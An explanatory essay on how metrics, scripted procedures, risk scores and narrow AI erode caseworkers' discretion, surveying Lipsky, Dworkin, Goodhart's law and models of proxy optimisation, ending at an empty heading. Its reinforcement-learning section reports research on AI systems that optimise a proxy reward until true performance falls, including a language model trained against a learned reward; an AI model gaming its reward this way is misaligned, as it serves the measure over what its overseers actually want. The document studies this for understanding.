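# How targets and standard procedures erode human discretion under narrow AI

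## What discretion, metrics, procedures and narrow AI are

Discretion is the freedom a person has, within their role, to decide a case on its particulars. Organisations have long limited it by judging staff against measurable targets, such as a waiting time or a pass rate, and by setting fixed procedures for common types of case. They often have good reason to, since officials can use discretion lazily or with prejudice as well as kindly. Agencies and companies now hand part of this work to narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, such as scoring fraud risk or ranking posts. Lawyers and political scientists developed most of the vocabulary for this subject, and gathered much of the evidence, before public offices began using machine learning.

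### One late form

Marta, an invented caseworker in a benefits office, receives a form nine days late. The regulations let her excuse a late form for "good cause". The claimant, Mr Hale, tells her on the phone that he had been in hospital, but his discharge letter shows that he went home two days before the deadline. Marta asks what the operation was, who lives with him and whether he has been late before. She then uses her discretion to excuse him, though a colleague might have refused.

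Now suppose her managers begin to record how many days each caseworker takes to close a case. The day count is a metric, a quantity that someone records and compares. Nobody in the office cares about days for their own sake. The managers want claimants to get correct decisions promptly, which is harder to measure, and a metric that stands in for a harder goal is a proxy. So far little has changed for Marta. Then the managers announce that anyone who averages more than ten days will lose the yearly bonus, and the metric becomes a target: a metric to which someone has attached reward, punishment or an optimising system. Marta may still excuse Mr Hale. But the phone call and the wait for a letter from the ward will take the case to day fourteen, and a refusal would close it this afternoon. She has the same authority as before, and using it costs her more. (Goodhart's law, the observation that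 a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once it becomes a target, concerns what happens to the day count next.)

Suppose instead that the managers drop the target and bring in a standard procedure, a fixed sequence of steps for a type of case. Their procedure is a script, so it also fixes the words. Marta must ask, "Were you in hospital on the date the form was due?" Mr Hale truthfully answers that he was not, and explains that he was at home and could not manage the stairs. His explanation is the fact that matters, but the script gives Marta no way to act on it.

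When a risk score replaces the script, Marta can choose her own questions again. A program trained on past cases shows a number beside each claimant's name. Mr Hale's is 82 out of 100, with advice to refuse. Marta is free to decide against the advice, which is called an override. But she must weigh what he told her on the phone against a number whose basis she cannot see, and if his story turns out to be false, the file will show that she had a warning.

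Finally, the office could let a computer compare the date of receipt with the deadline and post the refusal automatically. Marta then learns of Mr Hale only if he appeals and the office provides human review, in which a person must or may check an automated decision. Nobody has any discretion at the moment of refusal. Whoever decided that a claim nine days late should be refused exercised it months earlier, with no particular claimant in mind.

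Of these changes, only the risk score calls for anything like AI. Managers can run a target with a ledger, and a script needs only a sheet of paper. The automatic refusal, which takes the most discretion from Marta, needs only a very simple program. Even the risk score has an earlier version on paper, a points table that a clerk adds up by hand. Machine learning adds an estimate that looks like a judgement on Mr Hale himself, although it is based on how people with similar records behaved and none of Marta's colleagues made it.

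### Why Lipsky thought discretion would survive

Marta is a street-level bureaucrat, the term the political scientist Lipsky (1980) used in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* for a public employee who deals with citizens directly and has substantial discretion in doing so. His standard examples are teachers, police officers, social workers and lower-court judges. He argued that such people make policy as well as carry it out, because their separate decisions add up to what the agency does. If Marta and her colleagues excuse nearly every late form, the agency has a lenient policy on late forms, even if its regulations are strict.

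Lipsky gave three reasons why agencies had not removed this discretion, despite the trouble it causes them. First, many situations are too complicated for a programmed format; no police officer can carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Second, people want officials to respond to the human side of a case. A uniform sentence might be fairer across offenders, but the public also wants courts to consider the circumstances of a single offence. The third reason was legitimacy, because discretion supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the person across the desk can help them.

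More rules do not necessarily leave less discretion. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so long and changed so often that staff could apply them only selectively, which itself required discretion. Lipsky also collected cases in which workers got round rules meant to bind them. Hospitals for American military veterans could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission and needed, for example, a blood test before surgery. Few patients on the pre-admission lists were ever admitted. When the authorities began to allow outpatient treatment, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, while its new outpatient programme took in 148, including 51 from the pre-admission list. Lipsky inferred that the doctors had been treating outpatients all along by pretending they were about to admit them.

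His Boston example is less flattering. In December 1968 the city's housing authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, ordered staff to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many staff wanted to keep favouring the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally served. They interpreted the exceptions broadly, coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and worked on the files they could find while others remained missing.

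Lipsky picked these illustrations to make a point, and they don't show how often rules do bind. He granted that some public-facing work, such as handling gun permits, involves little discretion. His argument also has limits when applied to software. Because cases are complex, a fixed format will probably decide some of them badly, but an agency may use one anyway. The evasions he described required a worker who handled the file, whereas an automatic refusal goes out before anyone opens it. Lipsky did write that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines, but that was a claim about what the public would accept in 1980, and public opinion can change.

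### Weak and strong discretion

Lipsky used "discretion" for several kinds of freedom at once. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already separated them in *The Model of Rules* (1967). He was arguing against the view that judges make new law as they see fit whenever the existing rules run out, so he needed to know what people meant when they said that a judge "has discretion".

People who say that someone has discretion sometimes mean only that nobody can apply the governing standard mechanically. In the examples that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare take from Dworkin, a sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers has to judge who they are. Sometimes people mean that nobody can overturn the decision, as when an umpire rules that a runner reached second base before the ball. Dworkin called both of these weak discretion. Strong discretion exists where the authority that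 granted the decision set no standard for it, as when the sergeant is ordered only to choose five men. His men can still criticize him for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but they cannot say that he disobeyed.

Marta's power to excuse a late form for good cause is weak discretion, because she has to apply a standard and can misapply it. Her discretion would be strong if the regulations provided only that "the office may waive the deadline", with no purpose or ground stated. If someone proposes giving the good-cause decision to a program, an outsider can at least ask whether the program meets the standard more often than Marta does. Under strong discretion, nobody could compare their accuracy until somebody chose a standard, and whoever chose it for the program would have taken over the decision.

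### Rules and standards

Lawmakers decide how much judgement to leave to others when they choose between a rule and a standard. A speed limit of 75 miles an hour is a rule, because a driver's speed alone settles whether they broke it. "Drive safely" is a standard, because someone has to consider the road, the weather and the car to judge whether a driver met it.

The American state of Montana once had a daytime highway rule very close to "drive safely". The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (1997) required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the brakes, the vehicle's weight, the slope and width of the road, its surface and the view ahead. A driver named Stanko challenged the law. He had driven at 85 miles an hour, in daylight, on a dry rural road with little traffic, in a fairly new vehicle in excellent condition. The Montana Supreme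 Court (1998) concluded that the statute did not clearly forbid this and held the speed provision void for vagueness. According to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998), the vote was four to three, and the majority objected that drivers had no fair warning of what speed would get them a ticket. Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported that Montana had returned to a numerical limit, 75 miles an hour on interstates, day and night, and that support for fixed limits had already been growing after a rise in road deaths.

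With a numerical limit, drivers knew what speed was legal, but the rule suited individual cases less well. On its own, a limit of 75 mph is over-inclusive because it prohibits a careful driver from doing 80 on an empty road at noon, and under-inclusive because it allows a driver to do 70 in fog. A standard avoids both errors if the person applying it judges well. A rule still involves judgement, but Montana's legislators exercised it once, when they set the limit, which left less for drivers, police officers and judges to exercise in each case.

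In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule's content is set before people act, and a standard's afterwards. Complexity is a separate matter, so a rule can run to hundreds of lines. By this distinction, Marta's risk score is nearer to a rule, however many facts go into it, because its formula exists before Mr Hale posts his form. But he cannot read the formula to learn what to do. A score of this kind can therefore be as rigid as a speed limit and still have the defect for which the Montana judges struck down "reasonable and proper".

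### Whose loss it is

People who object that a system has taken the human out of a decision may mean the loss of the worker's discretion, the affected person's chance to be heard, or society's ability to steer the whole arrangement. One of these can increase while another decreases.

It is in Mr Hale's interest to reach someone who will listen to his facts and can act on them. Lipsky observed that people who talk to an official face to face expect at least "an open and sympathetic hearing". Marta could keep all her discretion and still deny him one by deciding from the file without phoning him. A strict procedure could secure him a hearing by requiring Marta to ask whether there was anything else he wanted the office to know and to pass his answer to a panel. He would then have more of a say, even though she would have less discretion.

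Society's ability to steer is the ability of voters, legislators and courts to change how the office treats late forms in general. In Boston, the discretion of housing staff worked against this ability, as clerks quietly prevented the integration that federal officials demanded. Black applicants would have gained from a rule that the clerks could not bend. In Montana, drivers lost freedom but the public kept control, since the legislature could replace a failed standard with a number and raise or lower it later. Disempowerment here means losing effective influence over decisions that matter to those affected. It can happen to a caseworker, a claimant or an electorate, and when one of them gains influence, another sometimes loses it.

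### Narrow by range, not by strength

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks the system does, not how well it does them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites as a prime example the computer Deep Blue, which outplayed humans at chess and could do nothing else. The paper also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 described narrow AI as performing a specific function "at human levels or better". General-purpose AI, by contrast, can do many kinds of cognitive work, including tasks it wasn't built for.

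Philosophers dispute where the line between narrow and general AI runs, and some doubt that there is one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. This ability is a matter of degree along many dimensions, and even humans lack it in some environments, such as the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any way of combining the dimensions into a single scale, or of setting a threshold on that scale, is arbitrary.

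A benefits office program that can only score late forms is narrow by any definition. A large language model that could write poetry and debug code, but which the office allows only to sort late forms, has general capabilities and a narrow job. Such cases make it hard in practice to tell whether problems come from what the system can do or from the job it is given.

A system that can do only one task may still affect a large number of decisions. For example, a system that can only score late forms may decide the outcome of every late form in the country. Can AI systems built for single tasks, working through targets and standard procedures, deprive people of effective influence over decisions that matter to them? If so, does the loss depend on how generally capable the systems are, or on the authority that institutions give to their output?

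## Why optimising a measure can miss what matters

Suppose that Marta's managers make the day count a target, and the office average falls from fourteen days to nine. Claimants may now be getting correct decisions sooner, but caseworkers could also have reached nine days by refusing late forms without phoning anyone. Goodhart's law describes this risk, but it doesn't specify how much harm to expect or whether the managers would have done better with no target. Economists and AI researchers have built models to answer these questions, and the answers depend on the kind of error in the metric, what the metric leaves out and how hard people optimise for it.

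### Where the law comes from

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank may notice that two quantities have moved together for years and try to influence one by controlling the other. But the pattern formed when nobody was using it for control, and it may break down once the bank does.

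The American social scientist Donald Campbell emphasised people's conduct. He wrote in 1979 that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The best-known wording of the idea is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in 1997, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and credits Strathern with popularising it.

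Goodhart's statement can hold even when everyone acts in good faith, whereas Campbell's is about corruption. Strathern's is the easiest to remember but the least accurate, because some targets remain decent measures under a lot of pressure.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

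Suppose the managers promote the caseworker with the best day count. She is probably quick, but she has probably also had a run of easy cases, because selecting for the best score selects for luck as well as speed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it affects every inexact metric.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A rule that predicts storm damage from its readings could work well for years of ordinary weather and fail in a hurricane.

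The causal variant arises when someone's actions change the relationship. A planner may use wind records to choose a site for windmills, but if she builds enough of them, the windmills slow the wind. This can happen even if her records were accurate and she understood them.

The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras and kill them, leaving the country with more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed", so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Marta would do something similar, though milder, if she refused Mr Hale this afternoon to keep her average down.

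Only the adversarial variant requires someone to game the measure. A program that searches for high scores can produce the other variants even when everyone involved is trying to help.

### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional variant can be stated exactly. Write M = G + e, where M is a measured score, G is the goal and e is the error. Suppose G and e are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a manager sees a caseworker's score of M = m, what true performance, G, should she expect?

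G and e have the same distribution, so if she knows only that they add up to m, she has no reason to expect one to be larger than the other. Their expected values are therefore equal, and each is m/2.

So a caseworker who scores 4 has an expected true performance of 2, and luck accounts for the rest. The gap grows with the score. Even so, a higher score always means a higher expected performance, so the manager is right to prefer it. If she takes the top 1 per cent by score, their scores average about 3.8 and their true performance about 1.9. If she could see G directly, she could choose a group whose true performance averaged about 2.7, while drawing lots would give an expected average of 0.

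The score is less useful for telling the top scorers apart. Across all caseworkers, the correlation between the score (M) and true performance (G) is about 0.71. Within the top 1 per cent of scorers it is about 0.30, because their scores are close together while their true performance still varies widely.

The slogan about measures and targets is only half right in this case, because although the score becomes a poor guide to differences at the top, maximising it does no harm.

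### When large errors are common

A normal distribution makes very large errors almost impossible. Under a power law, the chance of an error falls slowly as its size increases, which statisticians call a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation, M = G + e, and show that the effect of optimising the measure depends greatly on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. With normal errors they find only a very weak version, in which the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers falls towards zero extremely slowly.

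Now suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. If a candidate scores 10, at most 1 point can come from the goal and at least 9 must come from error, so the score is almost useless for judging how well the candidate meets the goal. As the selector raises the threshold, the average goal value of the selected candidates rises at first, then drops sharply, ending at the level that random selection would produce.

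On the way down, the correlation between score and goal turns negative. This happens because, when errors follow a power law, those that exceed a level x do so by an average amount proportional to x. With an exponent of 5, that amount is x/3. If two candidates have both cleared a threshold of 10, the one with G = 0 needed an error of at least 10 and overshot by 3.3 on average, while the one with G = 1 needed an error of at least 9 and overshot by 3 on average. The worse candidate therefore has the higher expected score.

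An overly strict selector does no worse than someone who draws lots, but she loses what a more moderate selection would have gained. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, it can be counter-productive to select a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole population. The limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of people come anywhere near that.

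The guide fails in the other direction when the goal also has a heavy tail. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, higher scores are more trustworthy, because a very high score most likely reflects real success. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that even when the error has the heavier tail, there is a case where the strong effect appears only when the selector takes roughly one candidate in four million. However, if errors are most extreme where the goal is worst, the average goal value among the selected candidates can fall without limit as the threshold rises. As a rough illustration, an investment fund that reports spectacular returns may be inventing them.

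They also simulated a simple recommender system that is hardly AI, just a fixed rule with one adjustable number. It shows a user a piece of content, represented by a number, asks whether they would like a higher or a lower one, and adjusts. The user's answers drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers choose how far the system moves at each step, using a model that underestimates this drift. Over 100,000 candidate settings, the designers' measure of satisfaction and the true one had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that did best on the designers' measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on the true one, where the best available setting scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this as strong evidence about real platforms, but it does show that a measure can have a correlation of 0.8 with what matters before anyone optimises it and still lead to a very poor choice.

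So far, apart from the fund and the recommender, the error has had nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. In the normal case, let v be the variance of the goal, w the variance of the error and k the covariance between them. When the selector accepts only scores above a high threshold m, the expected goal is close to

m × (v + k) / (v + w + 2k).

With v = w = 1 and k = 0 this gives m/2 again. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the result for goals that vary more than the errors do. The expected goal then rises without limit as m rises, while the correlation among those selected approaches zero. They call this the benign Goodhart's law.

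They also redefine the other two forms. In the weak form, the expected goal stays below its maximum however hard anyone optimises the measure, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the bounded goal with power-law errors is only a weak case, since the average goal returns to an ordinary level and goes no lower. Their own strong example has a heavy-tailed error whose large values occur mainly where the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. The result therefore depends on where the large errors occur as well as on how heavy the tail is.

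### What the metric leaves out

Marta's day count is correct to the day, so it contains hardly any random error, but it doesn't measure whether the decision was right. A different model fits this problem better.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so she cannot maximise every attribute at once. She gives an optimiser a proxy that depends on only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum level, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and raise the proxy further, so it would not have settled.

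For example, a worker might divide 12 hours among three tasks, spending a, b and c hours on them. The true value of her day is √a + √b + √c, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. Her employer's proxy covers only the first two tasks.

| Hours on a, b and c | Proxy, √a + √b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
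| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Until the hours are equal, the proxy is a good guide, because she was neglecting a and b. After that, she loses more on c than she gains elsewhere with each hour she moves. Most of the damage comes at the end. With one hour left on c, she is still slightly better off than when she started, but moving that hour too sets her back by 0.79. An employer who checked just before then would have seen a near-record proxy score and no cause for alarm.

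The loss stops at 4.90 because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on a task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no such limit. One is that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Public trust in a benefits office, for example, could presumably fall a long way before it reached its floor. The other is a mathematical property called compactness, which roughly means that if someone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result either requires more resources than are available or is bad. Diminishing returns help to produce this property. For instance, compactness holds if the value an attribute adds per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and that increasing any of them always takes more than a negligible amount of resources.

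A system that ranks online content illustrates the model. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes they choose.

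The theorem holds whatever method the optimiser uses, and the model does not assume general intelligence. The result applies even to a system that can only raise the proxy, provided it does so well and controls the resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in value, though this is hard for attributes nobody has listed. The other is to keep revising the proxy. At (2, 2, 8), a little more time on a or b is worth twice as much as the same time on c, so a proxy made of a and b is the right one for the moment. At (4, 4, 4), extra time is worth the same everywhere, and the employer should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such revision guarantees improvement if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for people to react. Managers who review a target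 once a year may react fast enough when clerks do the work, but are less likely to when software can alter millions of decisions overnight.

### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

Economists had studied the same problem in employees thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their staff respond strongly to incentives. In the standard theory, employers setting a bonus weigh the motivation it provides against employees' dislike of having their income depend on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that most jobs include several tasks, so a bonus also shifts employees' attention from one task to another.

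In their model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task and bears the burden of that effort. The employer sees noisy signals of performance and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal. In the central case, the worker's burden depends only on total effort, so a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the rest. A bonus for one task therefore becomes less desirable as competing tasks become harder to measure, and the best contract may have no bonus at all.

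If the 12-hour worker will put in her hours for a fixed wage and divide them as her employer asks, he gets a value of 6. If he pays her a bonus for a and b, he gets 4.90, even though he measures both perfectly. To do better, he has to measure c or give up the bonus. But if she would do nothing without a bonus, 4.90 is a great improvement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a dispute over linking teachers' pay to test scores, which opponents feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. They also give examples from business. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than independent agents when some parts of the work were hard to measure. A freelance writer might be paid by the word while a staff reporter on the same paper draws a salary. These patterns fit the theory, but there could be other explanations.

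An employer can sometimes avoid the conflict by redesigning jobs. In the model, it is better to give one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and someone else the other tasks, with pay that depends less on results. An employer can also restrict what people may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the alternatives, and that restrictions make most sense where performance is hard to measure. They would therefore let a salesperson on commission do more personal business in working hours than an official on a fixed wage.

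If Marta's managers accept this argument and drop the bonus for speed, they lose one means of control and have more reason to use others, such as a script. Targets and procedures can partly replace each other, so an office that gives up one for good reasons may still reduce her discretion with the other.

Unlike the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a caseworker such as Marta may spend time on an unrewarded task because she thinks it right or would be ashamed not to. A program that maximises a function of a and b puts nothing into c unless c helps with a or b, or its designers add a constraint.

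### Stopping before the fall

If optimising a proxy helps at first and does harm later, a natural remedy is to stop in between. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues worked out when to stop. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that bring more reward, a number its designers assign to outcomes. The designers can seldom write a reward that captures everything they want, so the reward is usually a proxy.

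Karwowski and colleagues used small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, a grid with a cliff along one edge, and branching trees. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random and made a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder and tracked the true reward. It rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which shows that the fall is neither a fluke nor inevitable. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, and it doesn't estimate how often real projects go wrong.

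Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a walker wants to go north, but her compass points 60 degrees too far east. Each pace along the compass bearing also takes her half a pace north, until she meets a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. She can still make progress on her compass bearing by following the fence south-east, but this takes her away from her goal. The compass stands for the proxy and the fence for a limit on what the program can do. In the mathematics, the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and optimisation moves in a straight line until it hits a face and has to turn.

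Now suppose she knows that the compass is wrong by at most 60 degrees. She can be sure that a pace does no harm only if it takes her at least 0.87 of a pace (the sine of 60 degrees) along the bearing. She gains a full pace each time in the open but only about a quarter along the fence, so she should stop when she reaches it. The early-stopping rule likewise halts optimisation once the proxy improves so little per unit of change in behaviour that some true reward within the permitted error could be falling.

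In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it can stop too early. The walker would have stopped even if her true destination had been due east and following the fence would have helped her. The rule also needs an upper limit on the proxy's error, and the guarantee no longer holds if the designers set that limit too low.

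Karwowski and colleagues cite a similar pattern in larger systems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a language model against a learned imitation of a "gold standard" reward, and the true score again rose and then fell. The fall was milder when the imitation was larger or had more training data. Later work cast doubt on the common safeguard of penalising a program for straying far from its original behaviour. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a 2024 result showing that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always some behaviour that earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low true reward while incurring only a small penalty.

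Public officials don't have the angle that the stopping rule requires. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, discusses a looser version that he calls "chill optimization", in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things start to get worse and then look for a better one. They only have to tell whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it. Neth admits that even this can be difficult. The damage may appear late or have an unrelated cause, and an institution may have legal reasons to carry on regardless.

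### When maximising a proxy does no harm

Neth also asks when fully optimising a proxy is bad. He accepts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that omitted attributes end up at their floors, but this alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off. He thinks compactness is the wrong condition to add. It is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if some floor is low enough, and floors may be high. It is also too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a lowest point, yet a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

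In one of his examples, optimising a proxy does no harm. Two attributes, x and y, share a budget of 5. True value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. An optimiser that puts the whole budget into y also maximises true value, because although x is worth having, each unit of budget adds twice as much value when spent on y.

To exclude such cases, Neth proposes a condition called Minimal Balance, which holds when the best achievable state keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy must then miss the best state. The 12-hour worker's case meets this condition because her best day includes four hours on c.

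Optimising a measure can miss the best outcome and still improve on the present. To conclude that it makes things worse, Neth adds a condition called Actual Balance. Some omitted attribute must now be above its floor, and every achievable state that puts it at its floor must be worse than what people already have. A worker who starts at (2, 2, 8) meets this condition, because her day is worth 5.66 and no day without time on c is worth more than 4.90. The condition fails for a worker who starts at (0.5, 0.5, 11), whose day is worth only 4.73, and a target that pushes her all the way to (6, 6, 0) leaves her slightly better off. Even a crude target may improve an organisation that has badly neglected what it can measure.

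Neth's way of calculating the loss can help an employer decide whether to measure more. Full use of the proxy leaves the worker 1.10 short of her best possible day. If the employer's only alternative is the proxy, he should pay to find out about c whenever that costs less than 1.10. But if she starts at (2, 2, 8) and he can also leave her alone, leaving her alone beats the proxy by 0.76, so finding out about c is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.34.

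These results describe the eventual outcome of optimisation. They don't show how soon harm begins, and a proxy may do good for years first. Neth grants that a proxy might be acceptable if people don't optimise too hard, but he finds serious problems with every remedy he considers.

### The conditions under which Goodhart's law bites

A target can harm Marta's office only if it leaves out something that matters and that competes for the hours needed to keep the day count down. A careful phone call takes up those hours, but a polite tone of voice adds no days, so the target gives her no reason to drop it. The office must also already be doing enough of what the target leaves out to have something to lose. In an office where claims sat untouched for months and nobody phoned anyone, a ten-day limit could hardly make matters worse.

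A published average puts less pressure on staff than a bonus does. How much pressure the office can safely apply also depends on how large the errors in the measure can be and whether staff can raise their scores without serving claimants. If a high score could come from an enormous error, or from closing cases that should stay open, managers should be wary of the highest scores. If errors are moderate and cheating is hard, they can reward the top scorers and expect them to be only somewhat worse than their scores suggest.

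Finally, somebody has to be able to notice the loss and put less weight on the measure. The managers see only the day count, but Marta learns about the stairs that kept Mr Hale at home. As long as she has discretion, she can correct for what the count leaves out, one case at a time. Under a strong target, each correction counts against her, which weakens one of the few safeguards against those omissions.

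These problems can arise without AI, but AI can increase the pressure to optimise and the reach of a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as optimisation becomes more powerful, and Neth adds that one badly chosen proxy does more damage in a system deployed worldwide than when a single person uses it. Both arguments apply even to a system that can do only one task.

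## How people change when they are judged by targets

Marta can respond to the ten-day limit in several ways. She can stop phoning claimants and spend the time on work her managers count. She can falsify the record by marking a case closed on day nine and continuing to work on it. Or she may come to believe, after a few years, that a good caseworker is a fast one. Each time, her managers see the average time to close a case fall, as it would if the office had really improved. Researchers have found ways to tell some of these apart, mainly in English hospitals and American schools, where staff were responding to published ratings and test scores rather than to AI.

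### What the English star ratings seemed to achieve

From 2001 the government gave English hospitals a yearly rating of zero to three stars, and it soon extended the scheme to ambulance services and other parts of the National Health Service (NHS). Each rating used about 50 targets and indicators but depended mostly on a few key targets, chiefly for waiting times. Newspapers printed the results. Six of the twelve hospitals that got no stars in the first year lost their chief executives. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production targets.

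The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

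Bevan and Hood didn't think anyone could take these figures at face value. Hospitals supplied much of the data used to rate them, and nobody audited it systematically. For 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, though it would take a lot of misjudgement to explain the whole gap.

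### Altering the record

Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. If staff record times honestly, the number of arrivals should tail off unevenly as the minutes pass, with no sudden drop at 8 minutes. But some services recorded a spike of arrivals just inside the limit and very few just outside it. Government inspectors concluded that staff in about a third of services had "corrected" late times.

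Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe how inspectors tested services whose figures broke sharply at 8 minutes. The inspectors fitted a trend to the arrivals recorded between 7:01 and 8:00, projected it over the next minute and compared the projection with the recorded number. In most of the services where they judged the break significant, the recorded number lay outside the 95 per cent prediction interval. One service had a spike at every minute because its staff recorded times to the nearest minute.

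The inspectors estimated that rewriting times had improved a service's figures by at most 6 per cent, while performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. So most of the improvement did not come from rewritten times. But staff had other ways to flatter the figures. Each service decided for itself which calls belonged in category A, and the share it put there varied fivefold across the country. The inspectors found hard evidence only once that staff had reclassified calls to suit the target. In 2006, however, an audit prompted by whistle-blowers found that six of 31 services had misrecorded response times, in some cases by changing a call's urgency after the job was done. Bevan and Hamblin found these problems of definition more troubling than the rewritten times.

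*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on their pupils' behalf in Chicago's multiple-choice tests. A class whose teacher changes the answer sheets should make a large gain one year and a poor one the next, because the pupils haven't learned anything extra. Its answers may also look odd, as when a block of weak pupils give identical correct answers to the hardest questions. Either sign can occur by chance, but in ordinary classes the two are largely unrelated. Jacob and Levitt used classes with unremarkable answers to predict how often the two signs should coincide by chance, and treated the excess among classes with the strangest answers as cheating.

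Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred each year in between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classrooms on at least one of four tests, depending on where they set the cut-offs. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, their method detected no cheating. The most convincing check was a retest under controlled conditions, in which scores dropped sharply in the suspect classes while other classes kept their gains. The estimate is probably too low. When they altered three answers for a quarter of a class, their method detected the change only 4 per cent of the time. They also left out teachers who only filled in blanks at the end of the test.

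Teachers cheated more when they were under more pressure. In 1996, new leaders of the Chicago schools raised the stakes of the tests, particularly for low-achieving pupils. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in others. A fixed number of dishonest teachers would not produce that pattern. Bevan and Hood feared something similar in the NHS, where honest managers could see colleagues profit from gaming the targets and learn how much they were losing by being honest.

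### Where the effort went

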